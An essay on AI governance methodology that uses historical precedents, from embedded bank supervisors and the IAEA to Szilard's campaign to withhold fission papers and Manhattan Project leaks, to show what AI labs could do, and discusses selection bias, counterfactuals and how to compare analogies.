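# Using past actions of firms, governments and research communities to show what AI labs could do

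## What the method is and where it came from

Researchers in AI governance sometimes study what companies, governments and scientific communities did in the past to work out what an AI lab could do now. An AI lab is any company or institute that builds the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI lab give a team of outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access that an employee has, so that they could check whether the lab keeps to its safety commitments. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes station supervisors among a bank's staff.

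Anthropic committed to the arrangement in the same essay, and Sam Altman wrote that day that OpenAI would follow, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. It is hard to know whether the banking example influenced this, but it at least helped readers picture an outsider who works in the building every day and answers to somebody else.

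A "precedent" here means a past action by a comparable actor, cited to illustrate or support a present option. It has no legal force, so a precedent set by banks does not oblige Anthropic to do the same.

### Affordances

Much of the vocabulary comes from Zach Stein-Perlman's *Framing AI strategy*, a post published in February 2023 by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The post describes ten "frames", or ways of thinking about how to make the arrival of powerful AI go better. Stein-Perlman labelled it "exploratory, brainstormy", and most of the frames get only a few paragraphs.

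One of the ten concerns affordances. An affordance is a possible action that an actor would take, or take a similar one, if somebody described it to them. Stein-Perlman, who credits the definition to Alex Gray, adds that the action may be only part of a plan. The condition about description matters most, because it excludes many actions that a lab could physically take but that no description would move it to take. He thinks affordances are worth looking for because there are probably very good actions that labs would happily take but would never think of. Finding them requires some knowledge of how the lab thinks and enough distance to see what it overlooks.

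Gray's example was the windfall clause, a company's promise to share extraordinary profits from AI. Labs were unlikely to invent such a clause but could adopt one fairly easily once someone else had written it.

In a footnote to the post, Katja Grace of AI Impacts guesses at why people miss options that are open to them. She suggests that in most situations, people notice only the few possible actions they have seen others take. Her example from technology is the Asilomar Conference of 1975, where biologists met to discuss the risks of the new recombinant DNA techniques. After that meeting, other groups could think of doing "something like Asilomar". She also thinks the details of who did it first often matter little. Grace had ordinary life in mind more than AI (her other examples are internet memes and telling someone to shut up), and she offers no evidence beyond the examples. But if she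 is right, her guess explains why a past case can be useful, even one from a distant field.

### The lists

Stein-Perlman drew up two lists of kinds of action, one for states and one for labs, and remarked that he had seen nothing like them. AI Impacts keeps both on its wiki. The state list, in Stein-Perlman (2023), *Affordances for states*, has eleven headings. They run from regulation and the nationalisation of companies, through research programmes on the scale of the Manhattan Project, to treaties and unilateral declarations. The lab list is longer and more uneven. According to AI Impacts' *Affordances for AI labs* (2023), a lab can, among other things:

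- deploy an AI system;
- make itself transparent to an external auditor, or to other labs;
- merge with another lab;
- commit to "stop and assist", which means to cease competing with another project and help it instead;
- improve its operational security;
- affect the flow of talent between labs.

In the post, Stein-Perlman notes that each item also covers choosing not to take the action, so the list includes withholding a system as well as releasing one. He also warns that some entries are consequences or characteristics of actions rather than actions themselves. For example, "acquire resources" describes much of what any company does, whereas "merge" is a specific action that a board can vote on.

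The wiki in a sense already contained Amodei's proposal. It had listed "Make themselves transparent to an external auditor" since January 2023, more than three and a half years before he wrote. That entry doesn't specify where the auditor would be based, how long they would stay or who would employ them, all things an executive would ask about right away. The example of the bank supervisor offers tentative answers to some of these questions.

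Stein-Perlman wrote that reading his lists might help someone notice a good tactic, but that innovative affordances are necessarily not yet part of an actor's behaviour. A list of what labs already do will therefore miss the most interesting ones. He then suggested, with a "maybe", that a list of past actions by similar actors "would illustrate possible actions, build intuition, or aid communication". The present method takes its aims from this suggestion, which he did not develop. In April, Stein-Perlman (2023) returned to the question of what levers actors have for slowing AI. He called the new post underdeveloped too, said he had not yet thought much about the matter, and copied in pointers to other people's lists.

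The suggestion partly addresses his own caveat, because an action can be new to AI labs but already used elsewhere, as embedded supervisors were. Looking at similar actors widens the search to everything that banks, chemical companies or nuclear powers have tried. It does not help find actions that nobody has ever taken. To find those, a researcher has to reason backwards from the goal, which Stein-Perlman calls the standard approach. He offers affordances as a complement to it.

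### Three purposes

He names three purposes. Each requires different historical evidence, so a case that serves one may be useless for another.

Illustrating possible actions is the least demanding use of past cases. A single case is enough, even one that ended badly, because the aim is only to show that an option exists. The illustration succeeds if someone who runs or advises a lab can now name an option they couldn't name before, in enough detail to say who would do what. One could test this easily by asking people to write down a lab's options before and after reading the cases. Cases add little for some options on the list, such as mergers, which every executive already knows about. They add more for "stop and assist", because few people have seen a company give up a race and go to work for the winner, and a real example would make the idea much easier to take seriously.

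Building intuition takes patience and many cases. Someone who has read about thirty companies that let inspectors in should begin to have a feel for how long such arrangements take to set up and who inside the company resists them. If the method works, the reader will make better guesses about a thirty-first company. The cases must include dull ones and failures, because a reader who sees only famous successes will expect success. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is a fair example of this approach. It compares the early governance of the internet, the regulation of consumer products and energy policy on climate risk, and draws "potential guiding principles" for AI policy from each. Its main lesson is about early opportunities to make policy and the value of public transparency during them.

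A precedent can help communicate a proposal. It has succeeded when someone who had never heard of the proposal can restate it correctly and object to the right part of it. Agreement is a poor measure of success, because listeners can agree with a vivid comparison while misunderstanding the proposal. Amodei's remark about banks, which takes up less than a sentence, is an example of using a precedent for communication.

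Commentators use precedents in the same way to argue about whether a proposal can work. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, a commentary on Amodei's essay, cites Asilomar as a case where scientists kept research from outpacing safety. It also cites the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid because of pressure to catch up with Airbus. The two cases are easy to grasp but support opposite conclusions, so a reader who sees only one will understand it clearly and miss the other side of the argument.

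### Who counts as a similar actor

Stein-Perlman did not define "similar". The actors compared with labs can be firms, governments, research communities or other powerful organisations, such as standards bodies and industry associations. A workable definition is that an actor is similar to a lab when the two share the features that determine whether they could take the action in question. Four of these features matter most.

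Resources are the first point of comparison because many options require money or staff. In the 1980s, the American government and semiconductor companies pooled research through a consortium called SEMATECH. A lab considering a joint research programme with its rivals can learn more from SEMATECH than from university scientists who had no common budget.

Rivals matter for any action that slows the actor down. The commentary in Homeland Security Newswire distinguishes Asilomar from Boeing on this basis, arguing that scientific rivals may manage to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. AI labs employ scientists and sell products, so both kinds of case are partly relevant to them. The commentary's writer thinks commercial pressure on labs is the stronger force, which seems reasonable given that Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to list their shares.

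Firms differ from governments most sharply in their legal position. A lab cannot regulate, expropriate or sign treaties as a state can, and it also faces limits that states do not. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination between AI companies are legally difficult and will need government support. The banking precedent is weakest here because a bank supervisor has a regulator's authority, while Anthropic let its evaluators in voluntarily. That difference affects whether a company can remove the people examining it.

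The last feature is control of a risky technology. Companies that make DNA to order have it, because customers could misuse their products. Their trade body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, therefore resembles a group of labs more closely than most trade bodies do. Governments with nuclear weapons also control a risky technology. The United States deliberately "leaked" to the Soviet Union the design of the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a warhead. Labs are not states, but this case is a reasonable starting point for a lab deciding whether to share a safety technique with its fiercest competitor.

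No past actor matches an AI lab in every respect, and a careful writer who uses a precedent says where it differs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* does this when it describes how oil and tobacco companies misrepresented critical data while policy was taking shape. The report states that it does not mean to suggest AI companies share those firms' motives, and it notes that many American AI companies have themselves acknowledged the need for transparency. The comparison rests only on the fact that companies in each industry held information the public needed.

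### Earlier practice, and the place of history in the field

Researchers used this method before the current terms for it existed. By 2013, researchers worried about AI had compared several historical cases. Katja Grace's study of the physicist Leo Szilard followed in 2015, then another comparison of cases in 2021 and Toby Ord's work on the first years of nuclear weapons in 2022.

Reviews of the field now treat history as one method among several. The fullest is *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, which divides the field into work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies options and work that recommends policies. The review places historical cases under clarifying the problem, among the "other lenses" alongside theory, abstract models, wargames and political philosophy, and describes their lessons as indirect. It lists the actions open to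 labs separately, under options. These include board authority to pause research and agreements under which labs monitor one another by seconding engineers. Stein-Perlman's suggestion amounts to using the historical record to fill in that list of options.

The large historical part covers how technologies develop and spread, how they affect societies, how societies react, what happens when people first try to govern them, and which tools of governance have worked. For the last two topics, the review lists failures as well as successes, which helps readers build intuition. The sorting is not clean, though. Asilomar appears among the failures, in an entry on the mixed record of scientific self-regulation, and twice among the successes, once as a temporary moratorium and once as a set of voluntary guidelines. None of these entries is a mistake, because whether Asilomar worked depends on what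 one wanted from it, but a one-line entry is too short to explain that.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 studies that use the history of nuclear technology to think about AI, several of which also draw on aviation, biotechnology or cyber security. It calls the comparison contested but defends its usefulness. The early studies, including Grace's and Ord's, tended to concentrate on the 1940s, when scientists had just discovered what was possible and nobody knew how to govern it. The focus has since shifted, apparently because AI has changed, and the review concludes that the most relevant analogy may change faster than researchers can complete a study of it.

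## What a past case can and cannot prove

How much a past case proves depends on what a writer wants to conclude from it. Imagine a chemical company whose scientists find that a profitable new product endangers the public in a way no law covers. The directors shelve it. Somebody advising an AI lab could use this story to support four different claims, from the weakest to the strongest:

- firms can hold back a profitable product for the public's safety;
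- something about this firm, perhaps its family ownership, made restraint easier and is worth investigating;
- firms in this position commonly hold back;
- holding back would work for an AI lab.

One case is enough to show that restraint is possible, as long as the restraint really happened. For example, a company that dropped a product because nobody wanted it, and talked about safety afterwards, did not show restraint.

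To show that family ownership is worth investigating, a researcher needs one detailed case, with minutes, letters or interviews that let a reader follow how the owners' wishes affected a firm's decision. The resulting hypothesis still needs testing on other firms.

Showing that restraint is common requires counting all the firms that faced the same choice, including those that went ahead and that historians never wrote about. More detail about one firm that held back doesn't show how common restraint is.

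The claim that restraint would work for an AI lab needs the most evidence. "Work" must have a definite meaning, for instance that fewer people came to harm and that no rival sold the product instead. There must be good reason to think the firm's decision in the past case caused that result, and the lab must resemble the firm in whatever made the decision effective. The claim can hold even if restraint is rare, since a rare action can still work whenever somebody tries it.

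### One success in 500 chances

One success shows that something is possible, but a vivid case can easily lead readers to assume that it is common. A small calculation shows how little evidence one success provides about frequency.

Suppose that firms have had 500 chances to hold back a dangerous product. A researcher wants to know whether they did so 1 percent of the time or 10 percent of the time. She searches the records until she finds one success, and her search is good enough to find a success if there is one. At a true rate of 1 percent, each chance has a probability of 0.99 of passing without restraint. All 500 pass that way with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. Her search therefore succeeds with probability

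1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993.

If the true rate is 10 percent, a search of 500 cases finds a success with probability 1 − 0.9⁵⁰⁰, which is almost exactly 1. If the rate is 1 percent, the probability is still 0.993. Finding a success is therefore only about 1.007 times as likely at the higher rate. A researcher who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of 50.2 percent, so she has learned almost nothing about how often successes occur.

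Now suppose that she lists all 500 chances, draws 20 at random and finds that firms held back in two of them. There are 190 ways to pick two cases out of 20, so the probability of this result is

190 × 0.1² × 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.285 at a rate of 10 percent, and

190 × 0.01² × 0.99¹⁸ ≈ 0.016 at a rate of 1 percent.

The result is about 18 times more likely at the higher rate. If she again starts from even odds, she should now be about 95 percent confident that the rate is 10 percent rather than 1 percent. She examined only 20 cases, but she chose them without knowing how they ended.

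The calculation treats the 500 chances as independent, but firms copy one another, so 20 real cases would carry less information than it assumes. The list is also hard to draw up, partly because people forget abandoned technologies, and it isn't obvious what counts as a chance to hold back. Restraint may look fairly common if the list includes only firms whose own scientists had warned them, but it will look very rare if every firm that ever sold something harmful is included. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, describes how debates about bias get stuck on this kind of disagreement over the right frame of comparison.

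### Selection on the outcome

Choosing cases by their outcomes can also make something look like a cause when it is not. The political scientist Barbara Geddes showed this in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990) by retesting well-known arguments on wider sets of cases.

Scholars who studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico noticed that all five had grown fast and that their governments kept organised labour weak. Many concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Geddes tested this by scoring developing countries from 1, where unions were free, to 4, where unions were illegal, wholly under government control or subject to severe violence. She then compared the scores with growth in income per person between 1960 and 1982. Among East Asian countries, the level of repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. Across the wider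 set of developing countries it accounted for only 7 percent, and countries with more repression tended to grow slightly more slowly. Slow-growing countries repressed labour about as often as fast-growing ones.

She did not claim to have refuted the theory, since a comparison of two variables can miss a great deal, but the scholars' evidence gave no support for it. A researcher who picked East Asia had in effect picked success, even though choosing countries by region looks harmless, because growth there averaged 5.2 percent a year, against 1.0 percent in Africa. Anyone who collects famous cases of restraint runs the same risk if people remember restraint mainly when it worked.

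Geddes tested Theda Skocpol's argument, based mainly on France, Russia and China, that foreign military threats help to set off revolutions. She looked at Latin American countries with the social structure Skocpol thought necessary and found seven defeats in war that no revolution followed within twenty years, and only one, Bolivia's, that fitted the theory. Anyone who believes that AI labs will accept limits only after a disaster can run a similar check by looking for disasters that led to no limits and for limits that came without a disaster.

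A study's end date can also bias its conclusions. Albert Hirschman argued that Chile's quarrelling interest groups would learn in time to control inflation. His figures ended in 1961, after two years of inflation at 5 and then 10 percent, down from 33 percent. Inflation rose again soon afterwards. A study of a company's safety pledge could go wrong in the same way if it stopped one year after the pledge.

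Geddes still saw a use for studies of selected cases. She wrote that they are ideal for digging into how something came about, and they turn up plausible causes. Such studies can show that an action is possible and that a cause is worth investigating, but not that the cause is real.

### What would have happened anyway

Even in a typical case, the action may have changed nothing. Perhaps the chemical company's product would have failed in the shops, or a competitor launched a near copy a month later. Claiming that the directors' decision protected anyone requires a claim about what would have happened without it, which nobody observed. The Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto* treats such "but for" questions as logically necessary for anyone who makes claims about causes.

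Researchers can partly establish what would have happened if a company that held back because of a danger had gone ahead. They can look for a close rival that did go ahead, or for sales forecasts that the company made before it knew of the danger. If the company later reversed its decision, they can check whether the harm then appeared. These substitutes for direct evidence get weaker as the event gets larger. A historian can compare one chemical company with another but has no second Manhattan Project to compare with the first.

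Cases are usually more informative when the action was less expected. Suppose a sceptic thinks commercial pressure alone determines what firms do, and an opponent thinks managers' consciences matter too. If a firm with no rivals delays a product, the sceptic might have given that a probability of 60 percent and the opponent 70, so the delay barely favours either view. If a firm in a close race delays a product with its survival at stake, the sceptic might have given that 2 percent and the opponent 20, so the delay is ten times as likely on the opponent's view. These numbers are invented, but in general, evidence supports a theory more strongly when competing theories made that evidence less likely.

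A past case of restraint is strongest as evidence when the researcher picks the firm for the pressure it faced, before finding out what it did. Someone who searches hundreds of desperate firms for one that held back may find one even if restraint is very rare. That case still disproves the claim that restraint under pressure never happens, but it may have an unusual cause, such as an owner's religious convictions, that no AI lab could reproduce.

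### Likenesses and differences

Whether a lesson from a past case carries over to an AI lab depends on how the two situations compare. The best-known routine for comparing them comes from *Thinking in Time* (1986), by the Harvard scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May. In May's version, as the Belfer Center describes it, the user writes the analogy at the top of a sheet of paper, draws a line down the middle, and lists similarities on one side and differences on the other. Anyone who can't list at least three of each should consult a historian.

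Neustadt and May wanted officials to do this before discussing what action to take. Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, describes the surrounding steps, in which officials first sort their beliefs about the present situation into what they know, what is unclear and what they presume, then ask what new evidence would change a presumption. Donato's example of success is the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which John F. Kennedy's advisers raised several analogies and dropped most of them, including the Suez Crisis and the Berlin blockade. But comparing a surprise air strike on Cuba to the attack on Pearl Harbor helped dissuade Kennedy from ordering one. *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (2006) recounts a contrasting case from 1976, when the memory of the 1918 influenza weighed on American health officials as they began a mass vaccination campaign against a pandemic that never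 came.

Listing three similarities and three differences tests whether someone knows the past case, but a comparison can pass that test and still be bad. The relative length of the two lists doesn't settle the matter either, because differences between two historical situations almost always outnumber similarities, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *History and Foreign Policy*. It recommends comparing the present with two, three or four past episodes so that no single one dominates.

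A difference between two cases matters if it affects the lesson. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis* (2025) makes this point about people who compare concessions to Russia with the Munich Agreement of 1938. Russia has nuclear weapons and Germany in 1938 did not, so anyone who draws the comparison assumes, perhaps without noticing, that nuclear weapons make no difference here. That assumption may be defensible, but it needs an argument. Users of May's sheet would have to give one if it had a third column for why each difference does or does not matter.

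### The objection that AI is too different

Many critics think AI differs too much from earlier technologies for any such comparison to hold, and they object most often to the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also largely software, which is hard to detect. Private companies lead its development, it changes quickly and unpredictably, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. On this view, a policy that suited uranium would be of little use in governing AI.

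In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University accepts most of these differences but thinks critics have misjudged the purpose of the comparison. Across the 43 works she reviewed, she found three uses for it that do not depend on close similarity between AI and nuclear technology.

Nuclear history supplies concepts. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states hold back from seizing a decisive lead because each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure. Stafford and colleagues combined features of arms races and patent races in a model of technological competition. They found that investing in safety can increase risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

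Past cases can also provide warnings. Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, and concluded that AI developers shouldn't postpone safety work until just before they reach powerful AI in the hope that secrecy will keep rivals behind.

A past case also widens the range of options people will discuss. After 1945, American officials seriously proposed an international monopoly over dangerous nuclear activities. A proposal for international control of computing power sounds less outlandish to someone who knows this.

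Hatz's reply is convincing about concepts and options but weaker on warnings. Some warnings depend on a difference between the cases, as when a scholar argues that inspectors could track uranium because it is physical, so the same inspections would fail with software. Hatz is right that the dissimilarity makes such an argument informative, though it still depends on the scholar knowing why the original policy worked. Ord instead argues from a past failure to a likely future one. This kind of warning requires as much similarity as an argument from a past success, because it holds only if AI secrets leak much as atomic secrets did.

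Hatz's review included only works that engage with a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations for AI, so it would have excluded work by a scholar who studied the nuclear record and found nothing to recommend. The review is good evidence that researchers can use the analogy in these ways, but it cannot show how often the analogy misleads them.

### An "IAEA for AI"

The longest-running dispute of this kind concerns the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in Abu Dhabi in June 2023 that a similar agency could oversee AI (The Star, *OpenAI CEO suggests international agency like UN's nuclear watchdog could oversee AI*, 2023). He still said in February 2026 that the world "may need something like an IAEA" (Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). In July 2026 he proposed a forum led by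 the United States, and named aviation safety rules, financial standards and the IAEA as models. Chesterman and Hall granted that his proposal was "not nothing" and argued for an international AI agency (*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, 2026).

Most of the studies in Hatz's review that discuss the idea stress its limits, even when they favour some version of it. On May's sheet, the comparison might look like this:

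| Similar | Different |
|---|---|
| Both technologies have civilian and military uses and could do harm on a vast scale. | AI is a general-purpose technology, and private companies lead its development. |
| Both need physical inputs that inspectors might track: enriched uranium for one, advanced chips for the other. | Chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect, and a developer can release a trained model in a way that has no nuclear parallel. |
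| Rival states share an interest in preventing some accidents and some thefts. | No event has produced agreement about the danger of AI as Hiroshima did for the bomb. |

The IAEA, founded in 1957, shows that such an agency is possible. It policed civilian nuclear energy even while the United States and the Soviet Union built up their arsenals (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Rivals can therefore accept a common inspector, and nothing about software changes that. But their agreement was limited, since the arsenals kept growing.

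The case also suggests causes to investigate. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, identifies two in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*: inspectors would need access to the largest data centres and the chip supply chain, and all sides would have to trust them as neutral experts. He thinks computing would be easier to monitor than nuclear technology. TSMC makes most advanced chips and only ASML makes the machines needed to produce them, whereas there are nine nuclear powers. Sceptics can dispute this, but both sides can then study whether controlling chips can achieve what controlling uranium did.

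We can learn very little from the IAEA about whether states commonly create agencies like it, or whether such agencies usually last. Altman's three models were all created and have survived. A fair list would also include failed attempts, such as the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected. Hatz's review doesn't give a success rate either.

The differences matter most for the claim that inspection would work. Brundage wrote in June 2025, during the bombing of Iran, that hardly anybody doubted the IAEA's main findings about the country's nuclear programme, yet those findings did not prevent the attack. Inspectors can establish facts without settling what to do about a country that won't follow the rules. They also could not establish some facts, such as whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. Brundage expects the same with AI. An agency could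 probably keep track of the ten largest data centres, but not the thousand largest, and it might never learn that a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its research. The 2015 nuclear agreement aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb. Brundage thinks a dangerous change in an AI system might take hours or less, though he stresses that nobody knows.

Even where the IAEA appears to have succeeded, we can't observe what would have happened without it. Brundage credits the agency with helping to prevent another accident on the scale of Chernobyl, but national regulators and reactor operators had strong reasons of their own to prevent one.

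So Hatz's reply supports the claims that an inspection agency is possible and that its causes deserve study. It does not support the claims that such agencies are common or that one would work for AI labs. The last claim still depends on similarity in the features that made nuclear inspection effective. Hatz would probably agree, since she distinguishes showing that something is possible and studying its causes from directly transferring a policy, which she says does require close similarity.

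Supporters of regulation have proposed other precedents, which imply different powers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which could block unsafe models. Semafor's *AI CEOs talk global standards at G7* reports that the comparison at the June 2026 talks was with the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders created in response to the Great Recession. An agency that can block a product has more authority than one that only inspects and reports, so people who argue over the right analogy are often arguing over how much authority to grant. They would do better to debate that directly and use the precedents to see how each kind of agency has worked.

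### The case record

Comparing cases is much easier when a researcher has asked the same things about each. Neustadt and May advised officials to put a journalist's questions (who, what, where, when and why) to the history of any issue. A case record does something similar for past actions that a lab might copy. It is a fixed set of six questions:

- **Who acted?** The answer should name the person or body that took the decision, because "the industry" cannot decide anything.
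- **What triggered the action?** A date helps here, since it lets a researcher check what the actor had planned before the trigger.
- **What did it cost?** Costs include lost time and ground lost to rivals as well as money. A firm that gave up nothing offers little guidance to a lab that would give up a great deal.
- **Who had to agree?** An action that a chief executive can take alone is open to a lab in a way that one needing consent from competitors or a government is not.
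- **How long did it last?** The answer should say who ended it and why, or that it was still in force at a stated date. This guards against Hirschman's mistake.
- **What followed?** The word is "followed" because events after an action may have had other causes. What rivals did next belongs here too.

The questions stay fixed so that nobody can leave out the awkward ones, such as the cost when a case is inspiring or the duration when the actor gave up after a few months. The researcher can also mark each answer as known, unclear or presumed, a distinction borrowed from Neustadt and May. Costs will often be unclear, because companies rarely publish how much they lost by deciding not to sell something.

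## Case histories of scientists who held back research

Physicists in 1939, molecular biologists in 1974 and influenza researchers in 2012 held back work they thought could do great harm. The Manhattan Project is included with them because it continued the physicists' secrecy under US Army control. The questions in the case record help to show who could have wrecked each effort and what the people involved gave up.

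### Leo Szilard and the fission papers

Leo Szilard was a Hungarian physicist who fled Germany when Hitler took power. In London in 1933 he realised that if a neutron striking an atom released two more, a chain reaction of enormous power would follow. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves.

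According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a history based on the physicists' papers and later interviews, leading British physicists were cool towards Szilard because they thought his chain reaction unworkable, suspected that he wanted the patent for money, and found secrecy alien to science. They were right that the mechanisms he then had in mind would not have worked. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary".

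In January 1939 news reached New York that German chemists had split the uranium atom. Szilard, who had moved there, saw that this might be the reaction he had been looking for. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought caution meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst.

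Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris. He warned that fission might make a chain reaction possible, and with it extremely dangerous bombs. He suggested that physicists should perhaps stop publishing on the subject and asked for Joliot's opinion, but said he was writing only because a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, but did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in mid-March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

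The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then argued at length with Fermi, who agreed to go along with the majority and asked the journal to delay publication.

Szilard and his friends now had a workable plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so that the date of arrival would prove who was first, but the journals would delay printing. Manuscripts would circulate among laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and Szilard's group brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*. Niels Bohr joined too, although he doubted anyone could keep such a secret from military experts. Only the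 French physicists had not yet agreed.

Joliot refused in early April. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. He and his colleagues also doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, which was unprecedented and, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, the team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. Copies would probably reach Germany anyway. An American press release had also wrongly implied that the Washington group had already announced the French result. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

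The Columbia physicists gave up on withholding their papers and let them be published. On 22 April the French physicists published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany warned their governments, and both countries began official research.

The outbreak of war persuaded more scientists to stop publishing on fission than Szilard had. British, French and German scientists stopped after September 1939, but Americans carried on. The American government's uranium committee left the matter to the physicists, so Szilard approached them one by one. He withheld a paper of his own on reactors and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis that was already in proof. Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper that described the easiest route to a bomb, using plutonium,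 though Turner hadn't realised it did. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish his measurement of how few neutrons carbon absorbs. He complied only when George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the Columbia group, asked him to.

In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley on neptunium, the first step towards plutonium, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, had persuaded the National Academy of Sciences' National Research Council to appoint a committee on publications. On his own initiative he asked journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them, and they agreed. The committee would release harmless papers and circulate sensitive ones privately. It expected to publish the sensitive papers later, with their original dates and a note on the contributors'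 public spirit. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to Breit while Germany was defeating France that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier.

Within a few weeks, and without a government order, American physicists had stopped publishing sensitive work on fission. They kept to this when Glenn Seaborg's team at Berkeley discovered plutonium that winter. The team sent letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details did not appear until after the war, according to an *Inference* review of Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy.

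It is hard to say how much withholding this research mattered. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German physicists measured carbon wrongly, ruled it out for reactors and depended on heavy water, which they never had enough of. But Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement in the same journal in 1940 and the Germans apparently didn't notice, so they might have missed Fermi's too.

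Katja Grace's 2015 study of Szilard was also lukewarm about his efforts. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz reports her verdict as "at best limited or ambiguous success". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) commissioned the study. Its summary, *New report* on Szilard (2015), gives her conclusion that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation. The delay may have made little difference, because Germany ended up far behind for unrelated reasons. According to *Are you really in a race?*, the Nazis decided in 1942 against a project on the American scale.

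Wellerstein thinks the campaign's main legacy was physicists' first serious system for reviewing papers on security grounds. Civilian officials and then the Army took over the system between 1939 and 1943. The people who built it expected it to be temporary, but Congress put nuclear secrecy into permanent law in 1946.

An AI lab could copy Breit by sending papers on dangerous capabilities to a shared committee, which would release most of them and record the dates of those it withheld. But journals have less control over AI research than they had over American physics in 1940, when nearly every important paper passed through one editor's office. An AI lab can publish on its own website, or use a discovery in a product without publishing it.

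### Secrecy in the Manhattan Project

The Army took over the American bomb programme in 1942, when the work moved from experiments to production. After that, secrecy no longer depended on persuading scientists such as Fermi to keep quiet. The Army hid its main laboratory in the desert at Los Alamos and split up information so that few people could see the whole project.

Secrets still got out. The project's official history records more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). That figure covers only what security officers noticed, and the worst losses came from people they did not catch at the time.

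Ord lists what Soviet spies learned about the atomic bomb and when. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report, Britain's study of whether a bomb was feasible. American scientists saw the findings at about the same time. In March 1943 the Soviets learned that reactors could produce plutonium for a bomb. In October 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos since 1944, passed on very detailed information about the implosion bomb. By one Soviet estimate, spies supplied 10,000 typed pages in all. Historians often say spying saved the Soviet programme one to two years.

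Some of the secrecy backfired. Ord reports that the Soviets guessed in 1940 that America was working on a bomb because the names of prominent physicists had disappeared from the journals. In August 1945 the American government published an official account of the project, the Smyth Report, and then deleted a sentence about "reactor poisoning", a technical problem it had meant to conceal. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and concluded from the deletion that the problem was important.

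Secrecy also made it harder to check for danger. In 1942 Edward Teller noticed that the heat of a nuclear explosion might, in theory, ignite the atmosphere. Further calculations convinced him and his colleagues that it would not, but nobody outside the project could review those calculations. Ord thinks this was a poor way to settle a question that concerned all of humanity. He notes that in 1954 American weapons scientists, who by then knew far more, still miscalculated the power of a test explosion, which was three times what they had predicted.

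Ord warns that AI developers shouldn't leave safety work until last, because their secrets could leak quickly. Key ideas from the British and American atomic bomb programmes leaked to the Soviets roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. If an AI lab with security as good as Los Alamos leaked at the same rate, its rivals would be close behind just as it turned to safety. Ord says he is guessing that spying will continue to work, and he concedes that the Soviets had unusual advantages, including an established spy network and many Western sympathisers.

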